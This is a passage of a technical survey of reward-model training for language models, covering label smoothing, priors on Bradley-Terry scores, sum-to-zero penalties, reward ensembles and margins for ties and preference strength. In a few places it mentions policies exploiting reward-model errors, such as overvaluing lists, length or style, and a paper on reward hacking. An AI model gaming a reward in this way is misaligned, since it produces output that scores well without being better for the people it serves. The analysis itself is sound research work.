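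In most reward-model data each pair appears only once, which makes invented games and smoothed labels equivalent. Adding 1/18 of a win and 1/18 of a loss to each compared pair gives the same training loss as 5% smoothing, apart from a constant factor. But a network shares what it learns across pairs. If raters choose a polite answer over a rude one in a thousand different pairs, the smoothed labels still correspond to odds of 19 to 1 in each pair, although the evidence supports a larger gap.

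Smoothing also does nothing for pairs that nobody compared. It can't determine the offset or the distance between two groups of items that were never compared with each other. Pseudo-games and the phantom both link such groups.

### What smoothing assumes about raters

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) uses a smoothed loss as a baseline and gives the usual argument for it, that the model can tolerate some wrong labels and overfits less. Taken literally, 5% smoothing assumes that one pick in twenty would favor the worse response, even for the most obvious pair.

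The random-answer term in the 2017 reward predictor uses the same error rate as smoothing but widens the score gap. It treats some of the contrary picks as mistakes, so a 90% record gives a gap of 2.83 instead of the plain model's 2.20. Smoothing treats the record as too extreme and reduces the gap to 1.82.

Smoothing can therefore count the same mistakes twice. Suppose every attentive rater prefers A, but 5% of the recorded picks are wrong. The wrong picks already limit the fitted gap to 2.94, and smoothing lowers it to 2.25. This is less of a problem for a network that would otherwise memorise each label separately, because the wrong labels then don't limit the gaps within correctly labelled pairs.

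A single smoothing rate also treats easy and hard comparisons alike. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. If raters made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, these figures would imply error rates of about 25% and 16%. But much of the disagreement is presumably over close pairs, where the Bradley-Terry model already predicts it.

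### Results from reward-model training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models with and without smoothing as baselines for their own method. The table gives the change in accuracy from smoothing, in percentage points. The first column of results uses held-out comparisons from the training source, and the others use separate benchmarks.

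| Base model and training comparisons | Held-out data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | −0.3 | −1.5 | +2.8 | −3.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | +0.2 | −2.7 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | −0.6 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +1.7 |

Label smoothing does not consistently improve accuracy. The RewardBench gains with 400,000 comparisons come mainly from its reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 12.1 and 5.6 points, while accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell in all four settings. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so these results do not show how far smoothing reduced the gaps between scores.

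*GRAM* reports somewhat more favourable results, but for a different kind of judge, which reads both responses together and predicts whether A or B is better. Its reward is a probability between 0 and 1. For standard judges of this kind, 10% smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.2 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The gain was 1.5 points for the smaller version of GRAM itself, which first trains on response pairs without labels. Smoothing rates above 10% reduced accuracy. Wang, Gan and colleagues also used the standard 8-billion-parameter judges for reinforcement learning, and smoothing raised the resulting policy's win rate against a fixed baseline from 6.8% to 8.8%.

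An experiment in *Secrets of RLHF* is more directly relevant to inflation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data and ranked the comparisons by their average score gap. They then trained a new model on only the top tenth. Its training loss quickly approached zero while its validation loss rose, as one would expect if the gaps were growing too large. Smoothed labels kept the training loss away from zero and clearly improved validation performance. For noisy labels, the paper recommends smoothing only if the developer can identify which pairs are noisy.

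Flipping each label with probability ε produces the smoothed loss on average, so experiments with randomly flipped labels are a further test of smoothing. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipping labels left accuracy largely unchanged up to a point but changed the model's confidence. Smoothing should likewise affect the scale of the scores more than their order.

In an additional simulated robotics experiment, *B-Pref* tested 5% label smoothing with a simulated rater that makes mistakes, with only marginal gains. The paper cites the 2017 predictor for this technique, although the 2017 formula changes the prediction rather than the label. *B-Pref* also passes its rewards through a function with a limited range, so the gaps between them were bounded even without smoothing.

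### Whelan's four requirements

Whelan sets four requirements for rating teams fairly, and several proposed priors fail one of them. Most of these priors fail the last requirement, that adding or removing a team that plays no games must not change what the prior implies about the other teams. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* repeats the four requirements as guidance for ranking students' work.

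| Prior | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|
| Flat (every score equally likely) | Proper distribution |
| Dirichlet (strengths share a fixed total) | Exchange of wins and losses |
| Jeffreys (based on how informative the games are) | Removal of a team |
| Maximum entropy | Removal of a team |
| Pseudo-games between all pairs | Removal of a team |
| Independent Gaussian | None |
| Independent generalised logistic | None |

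The flat prior gives the maximum-likelihood scores, including any infinite ones. The Dirichlet prior applies to playing strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores, and treats strong and weak teams differently. With three teams and a uniform Dirichlet distribution, the probability density for one team being 3 points below two equal rivals is about three times the density for one team being 3 points above them.

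With the Jeffreys prior, adding a third team that plays no games changes the predictions for teams A and B. The predicted chance that A and B each win one of two games against each other falls from 25% to about 22%.

Pseudo-games have the same defect, and it can be large. Whelan studied this prior as a member of a family that Davidson and Solomon proposed in 1973, and the maximum-entropy prior is the special case with δ = 1. If A has beaten B ten times and δ = 1/2, the gap between their scores is 3.04. Adding an item C that nobody has compared with anything reduces the gap to 2.57, because the invented games against C pull A and B towards each other. With ten such items, the gap falls to 1.40. A platform that used pseudo-games would have to reduce δ as its catalogue grew, or each new upload would shrink the scores of existing items.

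Independent priors avoid this because an item without comparisons doesn't affect any other item's score. The generalised logistic prior has a density proportional to [σ(s)(1 − σ(s))]^ρ for each score, which is equivalent to giving each item ρ wins and ρ losses against the phantom player. With ρ = 1, the prior on an item's probability of beating the phantom is uniform. Whelan also shows that a Gaussian prior with equal correlations between all teams implies the same distribution of score gaps as an independent Gaussian prior with a different variance, so such correlations add nothing.

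### When the ranking changes

If raters compare every pair equally often, none of these penalties changes the ranking. At the minimum of the loss, an item's wins equal its expected wins plus the derivative of the penalty with respect to its score. Both terms increase with the score, so an item with more wins always has a higher score. Smoothing changes the win totals but not their order, so it too affects only the scale of the scores.

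When the schedule is uneven, a penalty can change the ranking. In the baseball data, Toronto is narrowly ahead of Philadelphia without a penalty, but behind with all three penalties. Philadelphia won 96 games that season and Toronto 94, so Toronto's lead in the plain fit comes from the strength of its opponents. Penalties shrink the differences between opponents, so Toronto gets less credit for playing stronger ones and the ranking moves closer to one by total wins.

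Unequal numbers of comparisons matter more. In the earlier example, X won its only comparison and Y won 9 of 10, all against opponents with scores fixed at zero. With a phantom player, X ranks first if ρ is below 1/7 and Y ranks first if it is above. With smoothing below 50%, X always ranks first, because smoothing depends only on the share of wins, not the number of comparisons.

The shape of the prior can also change the ranking, even when two priors have the same curvature at zero. Suppose P has won 100 of 100 comparisons and Q has won 1,990 of 2,000, again against opponents at zero. With a phantom player and ρ = 1/2, P scores 5.30 and Q scores 5.24. With a Gaussian prior of variance 4, P scores 4.48 and Q scores 5.17, because the Gaussian penalty shrinks large scores more strongly and P has fewer comparisons to offset it.

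## Penalties on the sum of rewards

A Gaussian prior and a phantom opponent hold every score near zero, so they limit both the offset and the gap between scores. Two methods for language models penalise only the sum of the scores, one over each pair and the other over a whole training batch. Both methods centre the scores on zero, but neither directly limits the gap within a pair.

### Why an ensemble needs a common offset

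In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) penalised the sum of the rewards in each pair so that they could combine several reward models into an ensemble. A policy trained on one reward model can exploit that model's errors, which is harder if it must also score well on models with different errors. The team wanted to combine the scores cautiously, for example by taking the median or the minimum.

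These rules compare raw scores from different models, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the constant offset in each model's scores for a prompt. In the invented example below, three models score responses A and B to one prompt. Models 1 and 2 prefer A by 4 points, and model 3 prefers B by 6. The last two rows add 10 to both of model 1's scores and subtract 10 from both of model 2's, which doesn't change any Bradley-Terry probability.

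| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Median | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, centred | 2 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −3 | 0.33 |
| B, centred | −2 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −0.33 |
| A, shifted | 12 | −8 | −3 | −3 | −8 | 0.33 |
| B, shifted | 8 | −12 | 3 | 3 | −12 | −0.33 |

With centred scores, A has the higher median and B has the higher minimum. After the shift, both rankings reverse. The median is now model 3's score, because model 3 has the middle offset, and the minimum is model 2's score. When the offsets are far apart, each rule reduces to the score of one ensemble member.

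Huang and colleagues trained reward models on the same data with different seeds and found that the models' offsets varied widely. Of the rules for combining scores, only the mean ranks responses to a prompt the same way whatever the offsets, because the offsets shift the ensemble's score for every response to that prompt by the same amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the same summary the highest score only 40% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed,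 and 57% of the time if they shared one.

The next table gives results for ensembles of five of the largest models, each pretrained with a different seed. Each ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model judged how often its pick beat an ordinary sample from the policy.

| Rule | Win rate | Depends on the models' offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% | No |
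| Mean | 90.0% | No |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | Yes |
| Median | 88.9% | Yes |
| Minimum | 88.3% | Yes |

The mean did best, and it is the only ensemble rule that doesn't need a common offset. It also had the highest win rate at every model size on a dialogue task. The more conservative rules did better only for summaries ranked by the smallest models, where subtracting the standard deviation gave 73.1% and the mean gave 72.1%. The paper reports no run without the penalty, so its experiments show that ensembles help, but not how much the penalty contributes.

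A common offset also doesn't help when every member makes the same error. After reinforcement learning against the dialogue ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Each member had learned to reward lists, so there was little disagreement for a cautious rule to detect.

### What the pair penalty restrains

Eisenstein and colleagues include the term η(r₁ + r₂)² in the training objective, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses in a pair and η is 0.01. The formula in the paper has the wrong sign, because it adds this term to the log-likelihood, which training maximises. Taken literally, it would reward the model for raising both scores without limit, since the likelihood depends only on the gap between them. The stated aim is to pull the sum towards zero, so the term should be subtracted. The *Paper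 Index* in the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, gives the loss with the correct sign.

With two responses per prompt, the penalty is zero when one score is the negative of the other. A score of zero then means "halfway between the two training responses to this prompt". Models trained on the same pairs share this reference point, which the median and minimum require. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones both end up centred on zero, so the reference point isn't an absolute standard of quality.

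Rewards of +a and −a cost nothing for any a, so the gap is free to grow. An identity makes the difference from a penalty on squared scores exact:

r₁² + r₂² = ½(r₁ + r₂)² + ½(r₁ − r₂)².

The terms in r₁r₂ cancel when we expand the right-hand side. The first term depends only on the pair's midpoint and the second only on the gap. A squared-score penalty therefore limits both the midpoint and the gap, while a sum penalty keeps only the first term.

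| Rewards | Gap | Sum penalty, (r₁ + r₂)² | Squared scores, r₁² + r₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 and −10 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 | 100 | 52 |
| 11 and 9 | 2 | 400 | 202 |

Suppose the data contain one pair, compared once, and each response's score can vary independently. With the sum penalty, the best midpoint of the two scores is zero, but the best gap between them is still infinite. If we instead penalise the square of each score, with the same weight of 0.01, the best gap is 3.36.

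The gap is free only because each prompt has two responses. With three responses whose scores are a, b and c, and a comparison between every two of them, the three squared sums add up to

a² + b² + c² + (a + b + c)².

This is zero only if all three scores are zero. With a weight of 0.01 and a consistent ranking, the optimal scores are about 2.86, 0 and −2.86. The penalty now limits the gaps too, because the middle response's score can't be the exact negative of both the best response's score and the worst one's. The same formula would therefore give some protection against growing gaps to a developer who splits rankings of several responses into pairs, as OpenAI did in 2022, but none to a developer with two responses per prompt.

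### Reward centring in practice

TRL offers the pair penalty as an option called "reward centring". According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* page, the option is off by default, and the recommended weight is 0.01. In EasyDeL, another training library, the penalty is on by default with a weight of 0.1, according to its *reward config* page. The usual shift after training removes one constant for all prompts, whereas the penalty can also correct offsets that differ between prompts.

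A weight of 0.1 may be too high. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the pair penalty on reward models that score answers about images, using a 7-billion-parameter model and about 200,000 comparisons. Benchmark results generally got worse as they raised the weight from 0 to 0.1, so they left the penalty out of their final model.

Their benchmarks measure whether the model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly. Adding the same offset to all of those responses' scores doesn't change the ranking, so the experiment could show the penalty's drawbacks but not the benefit that Eisenstein and colleagues wanted. In principle, a very flexible network could centre every pair without changing its order, but a real network has to use some of its capacity to estimate how good a typical response to each prompt is, which may explain the decline.

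### A diagnosis based on hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a batch version for a different purpose, to keep reward models accurate on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the way Bradley-Terry training stretches the network's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the last layer computes the score.

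The score is the product of three quantities: the length of the last layer's weight vector, the length of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The weight vector barely changes during training. Its gradient has length

σ(−g) × |h₁ − h₂|,

where g is the gap and h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Early in training the two states lie close together, so the second factor is small. Later the states are further apart, but by then the gap is larger and the first factor has shrunk. In the team's experiments, the length of the weight vector began near 1 and stayed within about 2% of it.

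The gap therefore has to grow through the hidden states, which can move further apart or differ in a direction that lines up better with the weight vector. Hong and colleagues tracked the distance between the two states over one epoch in two 3-billion-parameter models. The average distance rose steadily and the distances became more spread out, with a growing tail of pairs very far apart. The team compares this with overconfidence in ordinary classifiers, whose outputs also keep growing after they have learned to label the training data correctly.

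This account explains well where the growth happens. The paper also names the spread in the lengths of individual hidden states as the main cause of poor generalisation, which is less convincing. The plotted lengths run only from about 174 to 186 for a Qwen model and about 91 to 93 for a Llama model. If two states point in the same direction and one is 2% longer, its score is only 2% larger. A difference in length also can't make one score positive and the other negative. Most of the gap between scores must come from direction, so the spread in lengths is more likely a symptom than the cause.

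### The batch penalty and its printed gradient

The method, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds λ times the square of the average reward in a training batch. With n pairs in the batch,

penalty = ((1/2n) × sum of all 2n rewards)².

The average reward in a batch is also the average of the pairs' midpoints, so the gaps cancel. If M is the average midpoint over the whole data set and V is the variance of the midpoints, the penalty for a random batch averages M² + V/n. The corresponding figure for the pair penalty is 4(M² + V). Both pull the general level of the scores towards zero, but the batch version does little about offsets that differ between prompts. Hong and colleagues used 128 pairs per batch, so V counts for less than 1% as much as M². (If training software computes the penalty separately on each processor, n is smaller and V counts for more.)

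The paper argues that the penalty restrains outliers, and supports this with a gradient in which the push on each response is proportional to that response's own reward. This doesn't follow from the penalty. Differentiating the squared average with respect to any single reward gives

(average reward in the batch) / n,

which is the same for every response. The printed gradient, r/n for a response with reward r, belongs to the average of the squared rewards. That is an ordinary squared-score penalty, equivalent to a Gaussian prior.

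The two behave very differently. For example, a batch of two pairs, with rewards 6 and −2 in the first and 1 and −1 in the second, has an average reward of 1.

| Reward | Slope of the squared average | Slope printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Gradient descent moves each reward against its slope. Penalizing the squared average lowers all four rewards equally, which pushes the two negative ones further from zero and leaves both gaps unchanged. The printed slopes pull every reward towards zero and narrow both gaps, and the pull is strongest on the outlier at 6.

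It is unclear from the equations which penalty the team's software computed. The reward levels in the paper's reinforcement-learning experiment offer a weak clue. During training, the policy's average reward rose from roughly 1 to 3 with the plain reward model and from roughly −0.75 to 1 with the regularised one. Rewards were closer to zero with the regularised model, but their range was nearly the same, as one would expect from a penalty on the squared average. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001. At that weight, a penalty on squared scores would allow a score gap of about 5.8 even for a single unanimous pair, so it might not have changed the range much either. A direct comparison of the score gaps in the two reward models would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

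### Four tests and three rival losses

For the main experiments, Hong and colleagues let an existing reward model, ArmoRM, play the part of the rater. They took 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a data set with four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 language models, and used two responses per prompt for training. The four tests changed different parts of the data:

- The in-domain test used the other two responses to the training prompts.
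- The prompt test used new prompts, with responses from the same pool of models.
- The response test used the training prompts, with responses from four new models.
- The combined test used new prompts and the four new models.

The in-domain test measured accuracy, and the others measured Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when the reward model orders the four responses exactly as ArmoRM does and 0 when it does no better than chance. Responses from unfamiliar models were harder to rank than responses to unfamiliar prompts. For a plain Bradley-Terry model based on Qwen2.5 3B, τ was 0.705 on the prompt test and 0.587 on the combined test.

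The paper compares the batch penalty with three other changes to the loss. The hinge loss is max(0, m − g), which falls to zero once the gap g reaches a chosen margin m, so a comparison stops widening the gap at that point. The normalised loss is

−ln σ((r₁ − r₂) / √(r₁² + r₂²)),

with r₁ for the chosen response. Multiplying both rewards by ten doesn't affect it, so inflating the scale brings no benefit. The fraction can't exceed √2, which means that the model never assigns a probability above 80%. It reaches this limit whenever the rewards are exact opposites, so rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 satisfy the loss as fully as +10 and −10.

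The third alternative adds −ln σ(r₁) − ln σ(−r₂) to the Bradley-Terry loss. The extra terms push the chosen response's reward r₁ above zero and the rejected response's reward r₂ below it, which widens the gap further. Hong and colleagues included this loss because, by their account, it should do worse than plain Bradley-Terry.

The table gives τ on the combined test.

| Loss | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
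|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Normalised | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| Margin-boosting | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| Batch penalty, λ = 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |

Across the four tests and four models, the batch penalty had the best result in 15 of 16 cases, but the gains are small. The largest in this table, from 0.587 to 0.611, means that the reward model orders about 80.5% of pairs correctly instead of 79.4%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B the gain is less than 0.001. The team trained each model with four seeds, but the results table doesn't show the spread across them, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

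The results for the rival losses only partly support the team's account. Margin-boosting did worse than plain Bradley-Terry everywhere, as predicted. The hinge loss is the most direct test of the idea that growing gaps cause the problem, because it removes the incentive for unlimited growth. But it beat plain Bradley-Terry in only 5 of 16 cases, which a poorly chosen margin could explain.

The margin-boosting and normalised losses also show that centring isn't enough. For any given gap, both are lowest when the two rewards sum to zero, yet both did worse than the plain loss, which depends only on the gap. The extra terms in margin-boosting are the classifier loss that Sun and colleagues studied, which lost its advantage over Bradley-Terry when few labels were wrong. Here the labels came from ArmoRM with no added noise, so the poor result for margin-boosting is consistent with their finding.

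### Less weight on style

Hong and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork preference data, a high-quality set of about 80,000 comparisons, and tested it on RM-Bench. This benchmark pairs better and worse answers that differ only subtly in content, and varies their style. The better answer has the more appealing style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the worse answer has the more appealing style in hard ones. The plain Bradley-Terry baseline was the reward model that Skywork had released.

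| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Between the first and last rows, accuracy rises by 7.9 points on hard comparisons and falls by 6.5 on easy ones, while overall accuracy stays near 70%. A simpler explanation than the paper's is that the model gives less weight to style, which would help when style favours the wrong answer and hurt when it favours the right one. The paper presents the gain on hard comparisons as a better grasp of subtle differences, but a better grasp of content should also have raised accuracy when the styles match, and there it fell by 1.5 points.

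Relying less on style can still be useful. Hong and colleagues cite the benchmark paper's finding that hard accuracy is the measure most closely correlated with the performance of policies trained on a reward model, while easy accuracy is almost uncorrelated with it. A policy can learn an appealing style much more easily than it can learn to be right, so it can easily exploit a reward model that overvalues style.

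Skywork may have trained its model differently from Hong and colleagues, so the first row isn't a perfect control. The second row suggests that this matters little for accuracy, because a new model with a very weak penalty gives almost the same results. It matters more for the paper's comparison of effective rank, a measure of how many directions the hidden states occupy. The effective rank of Skywork's model was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while that of the regularised model was about 33.5 on both. Hong and colleagues take the increase as a sign of overfitting. But the two models have almost the same effective rank on RM-Bench and differ only on the training data, and that difference could depend on the training schedule as well as the penalty.

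### Effects on the trained policy

In a first reinforcement-learning experiment, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, using the Qwen2.5 3B reward models from the four tests. ArmoRM's score for the policy kept rising with the regularised reward model but levelled off in the second half of training with the plain one. Offsets cancel in RLOO, so the benefit must have come from a better ranking of responses or from different gaps between their scores.

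The second experiment used the 8-billion-parameter reward models and evaluated the result with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with reference answers. A statistical adjustment corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers. The regularised reward model used λ = 0.001 and has a hard accuracy of 52.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 55.7% for the strongest setting.

| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
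|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with Skywork's model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the batch penalty | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The 7% increase in win rate given in the published abstract is relative. The absolute increase is 0.61 points, or about five of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop in answer length is much larger, at 39%. This fits the RM-Bench results, since length is one of the style features that reward models tend to overvalue. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of shorter answers of about the same quality, but only weak evidence of better answers.

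### How centring could help without limiting gaps

If the team's software penalised squared rewards, as the printed gradient implies, there is little to explain. With λ = 0.01, such a penalty would limit the reward gap for a single unanimous pair to about 3.9 and shrink the largest rewards most.

If the penalty was on the squared batch average, any benefit must be indirect. It may help by limiting the reward for features that nearly all training responses share. Suppose almost every response is in full sentences, and the network has drifted towards adding 5 points for that. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't correct this drift, because the 5 points cancel when both responses in a pair receive them. A terse but correct answer from a new language model would then score 5 points lower just for not using full sentences. A penalty on the average reward would pull the shared 5 points back towards zero.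 If this explanation is right, the gains should be largest on responses from unfamiliar models. But the average gain in τ was about 0.011 on both the prompt test and the response test, so the results don't particularly support it.

Another possible explanation for the shorter answers and the shift away from style on RM-Bench applies mainly to penalties that act on each pair. Answers to a request for an essay are all long, and answers to a factual question are all short. A reward model that gives higher scores to longer answers therefore gives the first pair a high midpoint and the second a low one, and the pair penalty increases. The network can reduce the penalty by relying less on length, while features that distinguish the two responses within a pair add no penalty. But the batch version divides the variance of the midpoints by the number of pairs. With 128 pairs, a standard deviation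 of 3 across midpoints and λ = 0.01, the penalty on that variance is about 0.0007, which seems too small to matter next to a typical loss of a few tenths.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to an independent replication, and its result was negative. It tested the pair version with multimodal models and different data, so it doesn't directly contradict Hong and colleagues. Other papers accept the diagnosis but propose different remedies. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) also focuses on the distance between hidden states, but treats it as a bias in how much each comparison counts. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a Kullback-Leibler term that becomes stronger as the predicted probability of the chosen response approaches 1. The paper proves that the loss for a single comparison then has its minimum at a probability below 1, so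 even a unanimous pair has a finite best score gap, which a penalty on the sum doesn't provide.

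## Margins, preference strength and the weight of each comparison

Apart from Tournesol's slider, the methods described so far mostly use only which response won. Raters can often say more, for example that two responses are equally good or that one is much better. Developers have added this information to the Bradley-Terry loss in several ways. Some change the best-fitting gap between two scores, while others change only how much a comparison counts.

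### Ties

Rao and Kupper proposed a model of ties in 1967. In their model, a rater names a winner only if the difference they sense exceeds a threshold α. With g for the gap between A and B,

P(A over B) = σ(g − α) and P(B over A) = σ(−g − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With α = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set α to ln 3, about 1.10, so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 2, A then wins 71% of the time, B wins 4% and 25% of comparisons are ties.

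Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Unlike the Rao-Kupper model, it keeps the ratio of A's win probability to B's at exactly e^g.

Suppose raters compare A with B ten times, and A wins five, B wins one and four are ties. The fitted gap between their scores depends heavily on how the developer treats the ties.

| Treatment of the four ties | Fitted gap |
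|---|---|
| Half a win for each side | 0.85 |
| Rao-Kupper, threshold also fitted | 1.10 |
| Davidson, tie parameter also fitted | 1.61 |
| Discarded | 1.61 |

Both tie models reproduce the 5–4–1 record exactly, so these data cannot show which gap is right. The simplest treatment is to count a tie as half a win for each side. The 2017 reward predictor did this, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier chatbot ranking that did the same.

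Most preference data sets force raters to choose. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) works out the effect of forced choices when raters follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin if they see no difference. In the example, A then wins about seven in ten comparisons, and the plain Bradley-Terry fit gives a score gap of 0.85 instead of 1.10. With this threshold, forced choices shrink small gaps by about a quarter and never shrink any gap by more than 0.51.

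The paper's correction seems to go in the wrong direction. It enlarges the network's gap before computing the loss, so the network fits best with a smaller gap than before. In the example, the fitted gap would be 0.65, even further from 1.10. The correction did improve results in the paper's tests, where a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with it won 56% and 54% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO, as judged by two language models. But enlarging the gap in the loss also changes the size of the updates, which could explain the gain.

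Chen and colleagues tested ties in DPO for translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored their quality automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better text as the winner, made the policies worse. The two tie models avoided this decline, and training with ties kept the policies closer to the starting model.

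In both tie models, a larger score gap in the winner's favour still always makes a win more likely. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that whether Rao-Kupper scores are finite still depends on how the comparisons connect the items. If A wins nine comparisons and ties one, the best-fitting gap is 3.31 with the threshold α fixed at ln 3. If the developer also fits α, both the gap and α go to infinity.

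### The margin in Llama 2

Meta's raters marked how much better the chosen response was on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* used these answers to set a margin m in the reward model's loss:

L = −ln σ(g − m).

A stronger preference gets a larger margin. In Lambert's example, the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3.

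Subtracting a margin m from the score gap shifts the loss curve to the right by m. Without a margin, the loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, and with m = 3 the gap must reach 5 for the same loss. If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and every comparison has the same m, the fitted gap is 0.85 with m = 0, 1.43 with m = 1 and 3.29 with m = 3. On separable data the loss still falls as the gap grows, however large the gap is, so a margin doesn't bound it.

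The margin loss uses the same formula as the Rao-Kupper probability of a win, with m as the threshold. In the Rao-Kupper model, the remaining probability is the chance of a tie, but the margin loss has no ties. With equal scores and a margin of 3, each response has a 4.7% chance of winning, and the other 90.5% is not assigned to any outcome. The fitted score gap is therefore not the log-odds of a choice.

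Meta found that the margin could improve the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially when the responses were clearly different. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, and larger margins had a stronger effect. Llama 3 dropped the margin, and according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvement from it had diminished as the data grew. The developers still filtered out pairs of similar responses. Lambert writes that using preference strength has not become standard practice.

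### HelpSteer2-Preference: three losses on the same data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected data for a fairer test of these ideas. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses. They first marked each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The sign showed which response won, and 1, 2 and 3 meant "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Under the guidelines, raters were to choose "slightly better" only for minor differences or matters of taste, and "much better" if only one response was correct.

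The team averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three answers were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Filtering raised agreement between raters (weighted Cohen's κ) from 0.49 to 0.88. Dropping the pairs that rounded to zero also removed most of the data a tie model could have used.

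The comparisons contain information that the helpfulness marks do not, because raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time when two responses had the same mark.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B with the plain loss, the margin loss and a new loss that multiplies the plain loss by the strength m:

L = −m ln σ(g).

They also trained regression models, which predict the marks themselves by minimising the squared error. This limits the gap between two responses' scores, because the score that minimises the error for each response is its average mark. If two responses have helpfulness marks of 4 and 1, the best scores are 3 apart, and widening that gap increases the error.

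| Training | RewardBench, from the base model | RewardBench, after helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

RewardBench measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The weighted loss scored highest of the three Bradley-Terry losses and was the only one to improve on the helpfulness regression model used as a starting point. When training didn't start from that model, weighted Bradley-Terry and regression scored about the same. The team concluded that the choice between them matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of each preference.

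The differences are small, though, and the team used RewardBench scores to choose among up to four checkpoints from each run. Other choices affected the score about as much. Keeping the pairs with widely spread answers lowered the best result from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the answers instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3.

### Why a weight does not set the gap

Multiplying a comparison's loss by 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times. If A wins 70% of equally weighted comparisons, three copies of each still give a 70% record and a best score gap of 0.85. If A wins them all, the best gap is infinite with or without the weight. Weighting by strength therefore doesn't change a pair's best gap, whereas a margin widens it.

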